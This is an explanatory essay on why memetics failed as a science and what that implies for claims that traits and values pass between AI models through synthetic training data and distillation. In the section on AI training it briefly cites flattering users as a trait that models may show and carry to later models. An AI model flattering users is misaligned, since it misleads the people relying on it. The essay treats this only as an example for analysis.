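# Why memetics failed as a science, and what that warns about claims that values spread into AI through training data

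## What is a meme, and what does it have to do with training AI?

A meme is a unit of culture, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of building an arch, that spreads because people copy it from one another. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word in *Memes*, the last chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He shortened it from "mimeme", which he took from a Greek root, to get a monosyllable that sounded a bit like "gene". Most people now know the word from jokes and captioned pictures on the internet, but the older sense is much wider. Memetics, the research programme built on that older sense, tried to explain culture as natural selection among memes and had largely stopped by about 2005.

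The idea has become relevant again because of how developers build AI. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text, and a growing share of that text comes from earlier language models. A model's habits, or even its values, can seem to spread through this text, much as memeticists said ideas spread among people.

### An example to set beside the gene

Most of *The Selfish Gene* is about genes. Dawkins argued that natural selection works on them, and that animals and plants are machines that carry genes around and help them multiply. He wrote the meme chapter to keep readers from concluding that Darwin's theory is a theory about DNA. He argued that Darwinism is "too big a theory" for genes alone. Genes matter in evolution because they are replicators, roughly things that leave copies of themselves, and DNA happens to be the replicator that prevails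 on this planet.

Dawkins needed a second case and found it in culture. His first example was birdsong. P. F. Jenkins had studied saddlebacks on an island off New Zealand and found about nine songs there, of which each male sang only one or a few. By comparing fathers with sons, Jenkins showed that young males learned songs from their neighbours rather than inheriting them genetically. Occasionally a bird got a song wrong, and the new version stayed stable for years and was learned by younger birds. Dawkins thought human language, fashion and technology evolve in a similar way on a far larger scale.

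Biologists had looked for ways in which religion or ritual helped people survive or groups hold together. Dawkins added another possible explanation, that a custom may spread simply because it has features that lead people to pass it on. One of his examples was celibacy among priests. A gene for celibacy would soon vanish because celibate priests have no children, but the habit could spread through teaching if marriage would take up time that a priest otherwise spends influencing his flock. Dawkins offered this example for the sake of argument and gave no figures for it.

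It is somewhat unclear how much Dawkins meant by this. In notes for the 1989 edition he wrote that his purpose had been "to cut the gene down to size", and that he was not sure whether human culture has what a Darwinian process needs. In *Gene and Meme* (2018), the psychologist Susan Blackmore, a leading advocate of memes, argues that he meant culture as a second example of a general principle. On her reading the analogy with genes is secondary, so a mismatch between memes and genes is no reason to reject memetics. The anthropologist Robert Aunger, in *What's the matter with memes?*, is far more sceptical of memes but agrees about the chapter's purpose. The chapter itself is less clear, since Dawkins wrote there that the gene would enter his thesis "as an analogy, nothing more", and some pages later set out to pursue the analogy further. The difference matters because culture must meet the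 principle's general definition to count as an example of it, whereas an analogy only has to be illuminating.

### What makes something a replicator

In 1982, Dawkins formally defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, 2001). This definition is so broad that it includes a page of random scribble if somebody photocopies it. So Dawkins also distinguished active replicators, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, have some causal influence on how likely they are to leave copies. Natural selection needs the active kind, so the useful sense of "replicator" is a thing whose features affect how many copies it leaves.

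Aunger sets four conditions for calling something a copy. The source must help cause the copy, the two must be alike in the relevant respects, the likeness must come from the source, and the two must exist side by side for some time. The third condition rules out many similarities. For example, two small children who both say "goed" for "went" may each have over-applied the same grammar rule, without either learning the word from the other.

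Dawkins named longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity as the three qualities that make a replicator successful. Longevity is how long copies last, and he thought the lifespan of any single copy was fairly unimportant. The copy of "Auld Lang Syne" in his head would die with him, but he expected copies on paper and in other people's heads to go on for centuries. Fecundity, the rate at which a replicator leaves new copies, matters much more. He suggested rough ways to measure it, such as citations for a scientific idea, the number of people whistling a tune in the street, or sales figures for a style of shoe.

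Copying fidelity is how closely a copy matches its original in the features that matter. Dawkins admitted he was on "shaky ground" here, because a scientist who passes on an idea usually changes it somewhat. He said he had twisted the biologist Robert Trivers's ideas in the same book. He also had no firm answer to how many memes a symphony contains. Both problems later caused difficulties for memetics.

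### Natural selection in a song

In the 1970s, the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles that are now the usual statement of what natural selection requires. Individuals vary, the variation is heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. The difference in success must also depend on the variation. If lightning kills half a herd, the survivors' traits may become more common, but only by luck.

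Lewontin's conditions don't require DNA, so a song can meet them. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everybody now sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". In his 1989 notes, Dawkins treated the extra words as a mutation. The line now has two versions, and because people learn the song by hearing it, a child tends to pick up a version that somebody nearby was singing. The altered line has an advantage because the "s" and "k" in "sake" carry across a noisy room, while the correct words have no consonants that stand out. Dawkins imagined a child who wants to join in but is unsure of the words, and who hears "sake" even though nineteen people are singing the right words and only one is singing the wrong ones.

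An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such an advantage compounds. Suppose one singer in twenty has the altered line, each new set of learners replaces the old singers, and a singer of the altered line gets twice as many learners as a singer of the original. The ratio of altered to original then doubles every round, from 1:19 to 2:19 to 4:19. After five rounds about 63% sing "the sake of", and after ten about 98% do. In general, if *p* is the share of singers with the altered line and *w* is its success relative to the original, the share in the next round is *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

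The process stops if any ingredient is missing. If everybody already sings the same words, there is nothing to select. If learners make up their own words regardless of what they hear, being more audible gives a line no advantage. If *w* is 1, the altered line stays at about one singer in twenty, apart from chance changes. It might still become universal, say because a famous singer recorded it, but then the singer's fame would explain the spread, not the "s". Anyone who explains culture this way has to consider such alternatives, because a count of who sings what would look the same in both cases. Dawkins proposed having a few people sing "God saves our gracious Queen" and watching whether the extra hiss catches on. Without such a test, his account of "Auld Lang Syne" is a good guess.

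Philosophers have found gaps in Lewontin's list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits one of them to Samir Okasha. Singers of the altered line might attract more learners on average, and learners might on average resemble the people they learned from, yet the line might still fail to spread because the singers with the most learners are the ones whose learners garble the words. There also has to be a link between how many learners a singer has and what those learners end up singing. Peter Godfrey-Smith makes a different point, that selection needs only some resemblance between parent and offspring, and faithful replication is a special case. So if people garble what they learn, that counts against memes as faithful replicators, but it does not by itself rule out natural selection in culture.

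### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. It computes each prediction using a very large set of numbers called weights, which are set by a training program. The program runs an example through the network, compares the prediction with the text that really followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Then it does the same with the next example.

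Pre-training is the longest stage. Developers train the network to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across a huge body of text that includes web pages, books, computer code and forum threads. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest of them. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues documents. Doing this well draws on a wide range of abilities. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which two former colleagues are after the same job. To continue it well, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and believes.

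Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting the weights towards helpful and accurate replies and away from harmful ones. They do this partly by having the model imitate good examples and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a person or an automatic checker scores it, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Fine-tuning means any further training on a smaller dataset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of extra training on a large collection of radiological images.

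People used to write nearly all the text used in pre-training. Now machines write much of it, partly by accident. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 5 million web pages and corrected for errors in AI-detection software. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages held text that a language model had written or edited, against almost none before 2022. They infer that earlier models increasingly shape the "conventions, style, and norms" of newer ones. The estimate is careful, but the inference goes well beyond it, because they counted pages and didn't measure what a model trained on those pages picks up. Developers also filter what they take from the web, so the share in a training set could be quite different.

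Developers also make such text on purpose. The *K2-Horizon* team produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes another open model, whose developers generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. They made about 6.5 trillion of these by rephrasing web text, so the content came from people and the wording from a machine. In distillation, a more direct method, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger and more capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

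### Explanation or resemblance?

AI training resembles the spread of memes because a model learns from text and its behaviour, which is mostly more text, can be used to train the next model. Models vary, and student models resemble the teacher models whose text they are trained on. Dawkins wrote in 1989 that computers were bound to host self-replicating patterns of information, but he was thinking of computer viruses on floppy disks, which arrive on a new machine as the same string of bits. A student model receives a sample of its teacher's text rather than its teacher's weights, and the training program finds weights that make such text likely.

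The simplest thing that might pass from one model to the next in this way is a trait, a measurable tendency in a model's behaviour, such as flattering users or naming the owl as a favourite animal. Researchers can measure a trait by asking a model the same question a thousand times and counting the answers.

A persona is a character that a model can play, with traits that tend to occur together. Marks and colleagues use the word for all the characters, real or fictional, that a model learns to simulate in pre-training. On their account, post-training refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

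"Value" is the hardest of these words to define. Here it means a broad trait, a tendency to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others across many situations. A model that praises honesty when a user brings up the subject has shown one narrow trait. To have honesty as a value, it would also have to, for example, admit a mistake in its code and refuse to write fake reviews. This definition describes only behaviour and leaves open whether a model has values in the sense that a person does. Marks and colleagues think it may be fraught to ascribe values to the model itself, but sensible to ascribe them to the character.

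Suppose a new model flatters its users about as much as the older model whose text it learned from. The flattery may have come through that text. But both models may instead have picked it up from the same human web pages, or their developers may each have rewarded flattery in post-training because users rated it highly. Even if the trait did come through the text, that would show only transmission. Natural selection among memes would also require flattering text to get into more training sets than plain text does, and to do so because it flatters. People decide much of what goes into training sets, often for other reasons. The *K2-Horizon* team, for example, chose its mix of data by the benchmark scores it predicted for each option.

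The phrase "values spread through training data" fits several separate claims equally well. The terms of memetics were ambiguous in the same way. The comparison with memes may explain what happens to models, or may only resemble it. If it is an explanation, we should be able to use it to predict which traits will pass to the next model, which will fade, and what change to the data would stop a trait from passing on.

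## How did memetics rise and collapse?

Dawkins's chapter drew only scattered responses in the years after 1976, according to *Betwixt the Popular and Academic*, Jesiek's (2003) history of memetics. Penelope Greene, who reviewed *The Selfish Gene* for a sociology journal, didn't think the chapter very valuable but predicted that it might get undue attention. The philosopher Mary Midgley objected in 1979 that even if imitation were the essence of culture, which she thought absurd, culture could not have units. Around then, several geneticists and anthropologists were working out mathematical theories of cultural evolution, mostly without using the word "meme".

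In 1981 the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reprinted parts of Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* in an anthology, *The Mind's I*. Burman (2012) argues in *The misunderstanding of memes* that the misunderstanding began with this reprint. Dawkins had offered the meme as a metaphor to illustrate an argument about evolution. Hofstadter and Dennett built a new chapter out of excerpts, so their readers saw the metaphor without the argument, and many took memes for real things that act on people. By the late 1980s American newspapers were treating the meme as a "virus of the mind". In Burman's view, Blackmore's *The Meme Machine* (1999) completed the meme's change from a teaching device into a supposed scientific object.

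Tim Tyler, who has written a book in defence of memes, disagrees. In *Was there a misunderstanding of memes?* (2012), he points out that Burman's own example of the "active" meme, the sentence about memes "leaping from brain to brain", comes from the 1976 text. Burman replied in the comments that Dawkins had not meant by those words what later readers took from them. Tyler seems to be right about the text itself. In the same chapter, Dawkins repeats his colleague N. K. Humphrey's remark that memes are living structures "not just metaphorically, but technically", which would be strange to include if the whole idea was a metaphor. Burman's account works better as a history of how readers understood memes. Someone who first read about them in an anthology might not have known that "selfish" was shorthand, as someone who had just read Dawkins's ten chapters on genes would.

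The name "memetics" came from Arel Lucas, a librarian who suggested it, by analogy with genetics, in a letter responding to Hofstadter's 1983 *Scientific American* column on memes. Most of the people who took up the idea over the next few years were engineers and futurists. K. Eric Drexler discussed memes in *Engines of Creation* (1986), his best-seller about nanotechnology, and compared spreading a bad one to sneezing on a friend. Lucas's husband, the engineer Keith Henson, described memetics as "germ theory applied to ideas". Elan Moritz, whose day job was with the US Department of the Navy, founded the *Journal of Ideas* in 1990 and published it through his own Institute for Memetic Research. He gave up after three issues for lack of money and time.

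Jesiek credits Dennett with the revival that followed. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett argued that human consciousness is a huge complex of memes, and in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) he asked whether there could be a science of memetics. But even if memes descend from one another with modification, he thought the chances of a science that could chart the descent were "slim".

### Readers before researchers

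The first books wholly about memes came out in 1996, and neither author was an academic. Richard Brodie had dropped out of Harvard, written most of the first version of Microsoft Word and then turned to self-help. He self-published *Virus of the Mind*, in which he warns readers that the book contains a live mind virus and promises them a better life if they learn to choose which memes to program themselves with. He said openly that he had chosen language to make people recommend the book to others. The book spent more than a year on Amazon's best-seller list and got him onto Oprah Winfrey's show. The other book, *Thought Contagion*, was by Aaron Lynch, a former engineer at the physics laboratory Fermilab.

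Blackmore's *The Meme Machine* was more serious and far more ambitious. She argued that once our ancestors could imitate, memes began to drive human evolution, and that this explains our large brains, our elaborate language and our kindness to people who aren't relatives. In the foreword, Dawkins reported finding more than 5,000 mentions of "memetic" on the internet, ten times as many as for academic terms such as "poststructural".

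Jesiek mainly argues that memetics moved towards academic respectability only after the idea had spread widely among the public. Fields usually develop in the opposite order, with results coming before popular books.

One effect was on the content of the theory. Popular authors liked to compare memes to germs and academics tended to compare them to genes, though many writers mixed the two. Aunger, in his *Introduction* to a collection of essays on memetics, explains that students of epidemics have mostly studied where a disease spreads, and can pay little attention to how a virus duplicates itself or mutates. Anyone who proposes natural selection among memes has to deal with both duplication and mutation, so the germ version of memetics, which sold best, left out the hard parts of the theory.

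Popularity also shaped who joined. Brodie remarked that he could publish such an "outlandish theory" because he had no academic career to risk. *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja 2020) describes memeticists as often lonely thinkers whose students rarely carried on their work. They also rarely cited one another. Dennett's 2017 book on the evolution of minds, for example, does not cite three of the main books on memes from the previous fifteen years. In an ordinary research field, doctoral students apply a supervisor's method to new cases and find out where it fails, but this rarely happened in memetics.

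Memeticists spent a good deal of effort on status. In the late 1990s Lynch began crediting the theory not to Dawkins but to F. T. Cloak, an anthropologist who had published a technical paper on the subject in 1973. Jesiek thinks this appealed partly because an obscure technical paper makes a more respectable founding document than Dawkins's best-seller. Bruce Edmonds, who edited the field's main journal, complained in 1998 that the quarrels over how to define a meme were really about who led the "tribe of memeticists" and who belonged to it.

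Probably the most damaging effect was that the popularity of memetics came to look like evidence for it. In 1984 the astronomer John Ball asked whether meme theory predicts its own success. But a catchy idea can spread whether or not it is true, as memeticists themselves insisted. Even Jesiek, an outsider, wrote in 2003 that rival theories of cultural evolution had failed to gain momentum or to find the academic and popular niches that memetics had. By 2005 memetics had lost its journal, and the rival theories later did well.

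Still, popularity can't be the whole explanation. *The Selfish Gene* was a popular book too, and the gene's-eye view of evolution has done very well in biology. But biologists such as George Williams had worked out much of that view before Dawkins explained it to the public. Memetics had no such body of work behind it, and the question in the late 1990s was whether anyone would produce one.

### The journal and the Cambridge meeting

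The *Journal of Memetics* was supposed to publish that work. It was free, online and peer-reviewed, and according to its 1997 launch announcement, *FYI:Announcement and CFP*, the first issue contained four papers and a book review. One of the papers was called "Macromemetics and the Re-unification of Philosophy". The programme of an early *Memetics Symposium* lists opening-session talks on whether "replicator" is a misnomer, whether memes are also "interactors", and whether "meme" and "viral information" are synonyms. A new field needs some discussion of terminology, but answering these questions would not have explained why one song or ritual spreads more widely than another.

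In 1999 supporters and critics met at King's College, Cambridge, for a conference called "Do Memes Account for Culture?" Aunger then edited the essay collection *Darwinizing Culture* (2000). The contributors disagreed about nearly everything. Blackmore defended memes as an explanation of culture, consciousness and the self. The anthropologist Adam Kuper doubted that "culture" refers to anything definite enough to explain. David Hull, a philosopher of biology who sympathised with memetics, advised its supporters to get some results before settling definitions.

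Aunger himself judged memetics severely, though he went on to write a book about memes. He wrote that the stagnation of the previous twenty-five years implied that memetics was a "non-progressive" research programme. The term comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged research programmes by whether they keep leading to new discoveries. Aunger conceded that the websites and bookshops made the field look livelier, but called this impression "somewhat illusory" because most of the work was still abstract.

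Memetics needed to persuade scientists such as Andrew Whiten, a psychologist who studies imitation in animals. His review of the Cambridge volume, *Plenty of profile but a dearth of results* (Whiten 2001), found most of the literature abstract or speculative. When one chapter suggested variations on a thought experiment of Dawkins's about copying, Whiten briefly hoped that a report of a real experiment would follow, but none did. He gave memetics "five to ten years" to produce results. Edmonds (2002), in *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics*, warned from inside the field that it had reached a "crunch point".

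### Counting the decline

The journal closed in 2005, near the early end of Whiten's range, because it wasn't getting enough good submissions. Chvaja counts 41 original studies and four commemorative ones in total, or roughly five original studies a year. He also reports that Edmonds searched Web of Science and found only 41 articles from 1986 to 2004 that used the word "memetics". The matching totals are a little suspicious, and one may be a mistake, but even twice that number would be very small for a theory meant to cover all of human culture.

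In the last issue, Edmonds published an obituary for memetics titled "The revealed poverty of the gene-meme analogy". *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015), a blog essay that agrees with him, quotes the main passages. Edmonds accused memeticists of "over ambition" because they had tried to explain religion and consciousness before they had evidence or detailed causal models of anything simpler. He also thought much of their work was redescription. Describing a change of fashion as the victory of one meme over another doesn't show that fashions have the properties of replicators, and it may tell us nothing new.

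Edmonds added a graph of how many papers on Google Scholar used the word "memetic", excluding the computing term "memetic algorithm". The number peaked in 2001 and then fell steeply, and he suggested that enthusiasm for memetics may have peaked. Tyler repeated the search in November 2008 and found that the number of papers rose every year from 1990 to 2006. He attributed the earlier drop to Google Scholar taking a year or two to index new papers, which means that counts for the most recent years are always too low. This is a good objection, so Edmonds's graph is not reliable evidence that interest fell after 2001.

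Tyler concluded that reports of the death of memetics were greatly exaggerated, but that doesn't follow from a word search, which picks up critics, passing mentions and people who borrow the term for other purposes, along with researchers in the field. The journal's closure is better evidence, because it concerns people who wanted to publish memetics research and had a place to do it.

The actions of memeticists themselves point the same way. In a March 2005 lecture, *Why is there still no science of memes?*, Blackmore (2005) accepted that no thriving science existed and considered possible reasons. The idea might be wrong or untestable, the work might be going on under other names, or people might find the implications too frightening. She said she was still "incorrigibly optimistic". Kate Distin published *The Selfish Meme* in the same year, but she kept the word "meme" out of the main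 text of her second book on cultural evolution in 2011. In an appendix, she explained that the word had become a limitation and that most people would not accept it.

Blackmore held on for longer. In 2019, forty-three years after *The Selfish Gene*, a small group she ran called the MemeLab met to discuss how memetics differs from the theory of gene-culture coevolution, its more successful rival. But afterwards she wondered on her website whether memetics was the same as conventional cultural evolution theory. "If they are the same, I might as well give up on memetics!" she wrote, and asked whether any testable prediction would tell the two apart.

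### What "failed" means

People who say that memetics failed may mean that researchers abandoned it, that it was unproductive, or that it was false. These claims are easy to confuse, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Researchers abandoned memetics. By 2020, Chvaja could name only two well-known scholars still active in it, Blackmore and Dennett. *The "Thinking Meme" Meme* (2021), a critique of Dennett's metaphors, also treats him as a significant exception to the disappearance of memes from mainstream social and cognitive science. Some defenders now have fairly modest aims. *Comment on Boudry* (2018), a short reply in a philosophy journal, recommends memetics as a perspective within fields such as psychology and history, "rather than a separate science".

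The word "meme" has become very popular. Nautilus' *The Meme as Meme* traces "Internet meme" to a footnote in a 2003 academic article, so the term was starting to spread just as the research programme was ending. People who share captioned pictures can use the word without believing that the pictures are replicators, or that culture in general consists of replicators, so its popularity is not a late success for memetics.

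The charge that memetics was unproductive is also largely right, though people dispute which research counts as memetics. Blackmore said in 2005 that research on imitation was flourishing and that work in robotics, neuroscience and animal behaviour had confirmed several key predictions of memetics. Tyler lists words, baby names, batik designs and copycat suicides among the memes that scientists have studied. But one can count baby names, and explain why some catch on, without assuming that a name is a replicator. To credit such a study to memetics, we'd want to see that the assumption contributed to it, for example by leading somebody to expect a result that other researchers did not.

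Blackmore's best attempt at an example of this is the European witch persecutions, in which courts and mobs killed an estimated forty to fifty thousand people. Historians have long wondered why the trials kept spreading when they caused so much suffering. On Blackmore's account, memes evolve for their own benefit and not necessarily for that of the people who carry them, whereas other theories hold that genes are the ultimate beneficiaries. The views do differ in emphasis, but Chvaja notes that gene-culture coevolution theorists never ruled out harmful customs; they only declined to make them central to the theory without more evidence. The spread of a harmful custom is therefore compatible with both views. To separate them, Blackmore would need a case where they predict different things, which she was still asking for in 2019.

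None of this shows that memetics was false. Chvaja measures success by how many scientists accept and work with a theory, and says this can't reveal the theory's objective quality. Scientists sometimes drop good ideas, and a field run mostly by outsiders with no students could have collapsed even if its ideas had merit. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier complained that memes "make no predictions and cannot be falsified". If he was right, no experiment refuted memetics, because its supporters left it too vague to refute.

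In his obituary for memetics, Edmonds separated a broad idea from a narrow one. The broad idea is that we can model social phenomena as evolutionary processes, and researchers still work on it in other journals under other names. The narrow idea, which he pronounced dead, is that culture has something close enough to genes to deserve a name like "meme". That idea depends on claims about what the units are and how faithfully people copy them, and we can't settle either claim by counting papers.

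## What was the unit of selection supposed to be?

Memeticists inherited their search for a gene-like unit from an argument in biology. In the 1960s George Williams argued against biologists who explained animal behaviour by its benefit to the group. He thought selection among groups would rarely outweigh selection within them, because animals move between groups and whole groups seldom die out. He also rejected the individual animal as the ultimate unit, because a body lives only once while copies of its genes can last more or less indefinitely. He concluded that the gene is the unit of selection, the thing whose differing success in leaving copies drives evolution.

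Dawkins extended the argument from genes to replicators in general, and Chvaja thinks this step trapped Dawkins's followers. If culture evolves by natural selection, and selection always needs replicators, then culture must contain replicators, and someone has to identify them.

The unit must also let us tell what counts as a copy, what it competes with and which version is winning. The formula for the spread of "the sake of auld lang syne" works because everybody who sings the line sings one version or the other. For most of culture, these things are harder to tell.

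### Four notes or a whole symphony?

Many people know the four-note opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony without having heard the rest. Dawkins counted such a phrase as a meme if it was distinctive and memorable enough to lift out of the whole work. *Darwinism, Memes, and Creativity* (Kronfeldner, 2005), a philosophical critique of memetics, presents this alongside a similar rule from Dennett, who took the units to be the smallest elements that replicate reliably and often. By Dennett's rule, a theme from Beethoven's Seventh is a meme, but the notes D, F sharp and A are not. Heylighen (1994), in *Modelling meme units*, proposed even smaller units. He suggested that a remembered melody might be a chain of rules such as "if C, then E", in which case the Fifth shares some of its units with many other tunes.

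Gil-White (2008) gives the most careful answer in *Let the meme be (a meme)*, and thinks the question conflates several things. One is the belief that Beethoven's Fifth deserves a performance, which competes with beliefs about other pieces. Another is the belief that an orchestra should play a piece from beginning to end. A third is the fragment that listeners remember, which competes with other fragments for a place in memory. One of these can succeed while another fails. When "The Macarena" was a hit, many people couldn't get the tune out of their heads but wanted never to hear it again, so the fragment was doing well while the wish to play the song was declining.

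The table shows how much depends on the choice.

| If the meme is | A copy is | Its competitors are | It succeeds when |
|---|---|---|---|
| the four notes | another person's memory of them | other catchy fragments | more people remember them |
| the full melody | a rendering of the whole melody | other melodies, and shortened versions of this one | more people can get to the end |
| the symphony | another performance | other pieces an orchestra might play | orchestras play it more often |
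| the habit of humming it | another person who hums it | whistling it, or keeping quiet | more people hum it |

Someone who hums four notes and stops has made a perfect copy of the first item and a failed copy of the second.

The choice of unit can even reverse the result. Suppose that 300 of a town's 1,000 residents hum the four notes when a pollster asks them for a classical tune, and that 400 do so a year later. That same year, the local orchestra cuts the symphony from four of its forty concerts to two. In the "Auld Lang Syne" formula, a variant spreads when its relative success, *w*, is above 1. Here *w* is about 1.6 for the four notes and about 0.5 for the symphony. Both figures are correct, so "Beethoven's Fifth is a successful meme" has no definite meaning until we specify whether the meme is the four notes or the symphony.

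### Memes inside heads

By 1982 Dawkins had decided that a meme is a unit of information in a brain, and that words, music and skills are its outward effects, much as an eye is an effect of genes. Several memeticists tried to make this more precise and arrived at different definitions, which Chvaja has catalogued. Delius placed memes in the connections between nerve cells, but identified them with the meaning stored there, which could be the same in different connections, just as a song can be the same on vinyl and on CD. Aunger, in *The Electric Meme* (2002), defined a meme as an electrical state, the readiness of certain nerve cells to fire. Distin defined memes as mental representations.

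Lynch added the condition that a memory counts as a meme only if it came from someone else. Somebody who hears about an earthquake on the news has a meme, but somebody who lives through it has only a memory. By the same rule, a pianist who came up with Beethoven's four notes by accident wouldn't have the meme.

None of these definitions gave a way to count memes. To find out whether two people who hum the theme have the same meme, we would have to compare their brains, and according to Kronfeldner nobody in the debate expects an idea to look the same in different brains. A violinist may remember the theme partly as finger movements, and a concertgoer only as sound. They may share a meme by Delius's definition, though we can't check, but they probably don't by Aunger's, in which case the tune has spread without a meme spreading.

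We can't safely infer the rules in people's heads from their behaviour either. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the rival theory of gene-culture coevolution, gave an example from English. If adults who pronounce "whether" and "weather" differently take up a dialect that makes no distinction, they keep their old rules and add another that overrides them. Their children never hear the difference, so they learn simpler rules. Parents and children then sound alike but have different rules in their heads.

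### Memes outside heads

William Benzon reversed this view. In a 1996 article, which he quotes in *Where are memes again* (2010), he proposed that physical culture, including pots, looms, songs and written words, plays the part of the genes. On the website of Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology, he addressed the objection that words on a page are just splotches to somebody who can't read. He answered by treating the reader's thoughts as the counterpart of an animal's body, which genes help to build but which is not itself a gene.

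Gatherer's *Why the thought contagion metaphor is retarding the progress of memetics* (1998) proposed keeping the word "meme" for replicating cultural phenomena that researchers can observe or measure directly. For Beethoven's Fifth, that means performances, scores, recordings and audible humming. This makes counting possible, but it can count the wrong thing, because a warehouse full of unsold CDs would register as a success for the symphony.

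Kronfeldner objects that behaviour and artefacts are consequences of ideas, so a theory that counts only them leaves out whatever generates culture. She cites the anthropologist Maurice Bloch's argument that even if the Italian habit of making pasta came from China, it needn't mean the same to Italians as to the Chinese. This is a fair warning about what we can learn from the counts, but it seems too strong as an objection to counting. Gregor Mendel counted visible features of pea plants, which are consequences of genes, and inferred something about the causes from the pattern in his counts. Gatherer's rule would at least have let memeticists start in the same way.

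### Whatever people imitate

Blackmore defines a meme as whatever people pass on by imitation, so the four notes and the whole symphony both qualify. She does not choose between brains and objects as the place where memes exist. *Memetic Science* (Moritz, 1990) had already defined memes almost as broadly, as virtually any unit of culture or behaviour that people copy with some fidelity.

Blackmore does exclude some kinds of learning. In *The meme's eye view* she rules out conditioning, because nothing passes from one individual to another. Among other memeticists, Brodie included all conditioning, and Liane Gabora included every mental representation, however a person acquired it. If a child comes to dread Beethoven's Fifth because a teacher always plays it before a test, the dread is a meme for Brodie but not for Blackmore. For Gabora, the symphony's theme was a meme as soon as Beethoven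 thought of it, before anyone else had heard it.

Blackmore's definition makes it easy to show that memes exist, since people plainly imitate one another. Gil-White complains that it makes this too easy. Blackmore argues that memes exist as long as some kind of information passes between people, and then calls them replicators. In Gil-White's view, the meaning of "replicator" has changed unnoticed. A unit used to have to be a replicator before anyone could apply Darwin's theory to it, but now the word is a name for any unit to which someone applies the theory. The definition is also little use for counting memes. An orchestra playing Beethoven's Fifth may be copying one meme or several hundred, so we can't calculate a meme's share of any total.

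Dennett's favourite memes were words, which he wrote in 2017 are memes "non-metaphorically and literally". Words are good candidates because speakers usually agree on whether two sounds are the same word, and we can count words in books. But he also counted music, dancing and ways of making axes as memes, where the counterpart of a word is much less obvious. Elsewhere he identified memes by their meaning, so that translations of *West Side Story* share a story even if they don't share a single sentence. Meaning seems unlikely to help identify a meme made of four notes.

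Kronfeldner finds another slip in Dennett's comparison, which likens what an idea is about to what a gene does. A gene for eyes helps make an eye, but the idea of the moon does not help make the moon.

### Bundles of memes

A memeplex is a group of memes that survive better together than they would alone. Religions, conspiracy theories and scientific theories are standard examples. Beethoven's Fifth Symphony might be another, if we group its themes with the skills of violin playing, the custom of performing symphonies whole and the belief that violinists should be paid.

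According to Chvaja, the term "memeplex" let Blackmore avoid saying where one meme stops and the next begins. He also finds it odd that memeplexes supposedly spread because of how well their memes do as a group, since memetics grew out of an argument against group selection in biology.

Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, is less strict about boundaries and argues that the unit of culture depends on how finely we choose to look. A major chord, for example, depends on the distances between its notes, not on any particular pitch. Listeners would likewise recognise Beethoven's opening in another key, even though every note had changed. Even the smallest plausible meme in the symphony is therefore a pattern of relations among smaller parts.

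If memes nest inside one another like this, we need a way to tell a real bundle from an arbitrary list. The parts of a real bundle would spread together more often than chance predicts, and each would spread more successfully inside the bundle than outside it. Without evidence of both, "memeplex" is only a label for things that occur together. The same worry applies to the personas of language models.

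### The gene came before the molecule

Memeticists agreed on the word "meme" but never on what it named. Aunger points out that the biologist E. O. Wilson, who had coined "culturgen" for much the same thing, used "meme" seven times in his book *Consilience* and "culturgen" only once.

Chvaja traces this to the order of discovery. In genetics, the regularities came first. Mendel crossed pea plants and found that traits that vanished in one generation returned in about a quarter of the next, though he didn't know what in the plant carried them. Biologists later combined his findings with Darwin's independently developed theory of natural selection. By the time James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, biologists already had half a century of results about inheritance to explain.

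Memetics worked in the opposite order from genetics. Dawkins already knew that genes are made of DNA when he generalised from genes to replicators and then inferred memes from replicators. His followers went looking for the meme itself, but they had no results like Mendel's for it to explain. Dawkins conceded this in 1999: "Memes have not yet found their Watson and Crick; they even lack their Mendel."

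Blackmore replies to Chvaja that it is mostly critics who have worried about units, and that memeticists who think of memes as abstract information don't need to. This is true of her own work, but Delius, Aunger, Lynch, Distin, Benzon and Gatherer all tried to say what memes are or where to find them. One contributor to the *Memetics Symposium* also thought that further progress required theories that were supported by evidence and had operational definitions, which tell a researcher what to measure.

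### Did Darwin need a gene?

Blackmore also replies that Darwin formulated natural selection without a concept of the gene. He did, but he could see that offspring resemble their parents, and breeders had relied on this for centuries. His argument requires that resemblance but not an explanation of it. So memeticists can leave the unit undefined wherever somebody has shown a similar resemblance, for example that the version of a tune people learn depends on the version they heard.

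The reply also creates a problem for memetics, because if we can study selection without knowing the units, we can study it in culture without believing in memes. Chvaja reports that Boyd and Richerson did this by putting aside the question of what cultural units are and working with traits they could observe.

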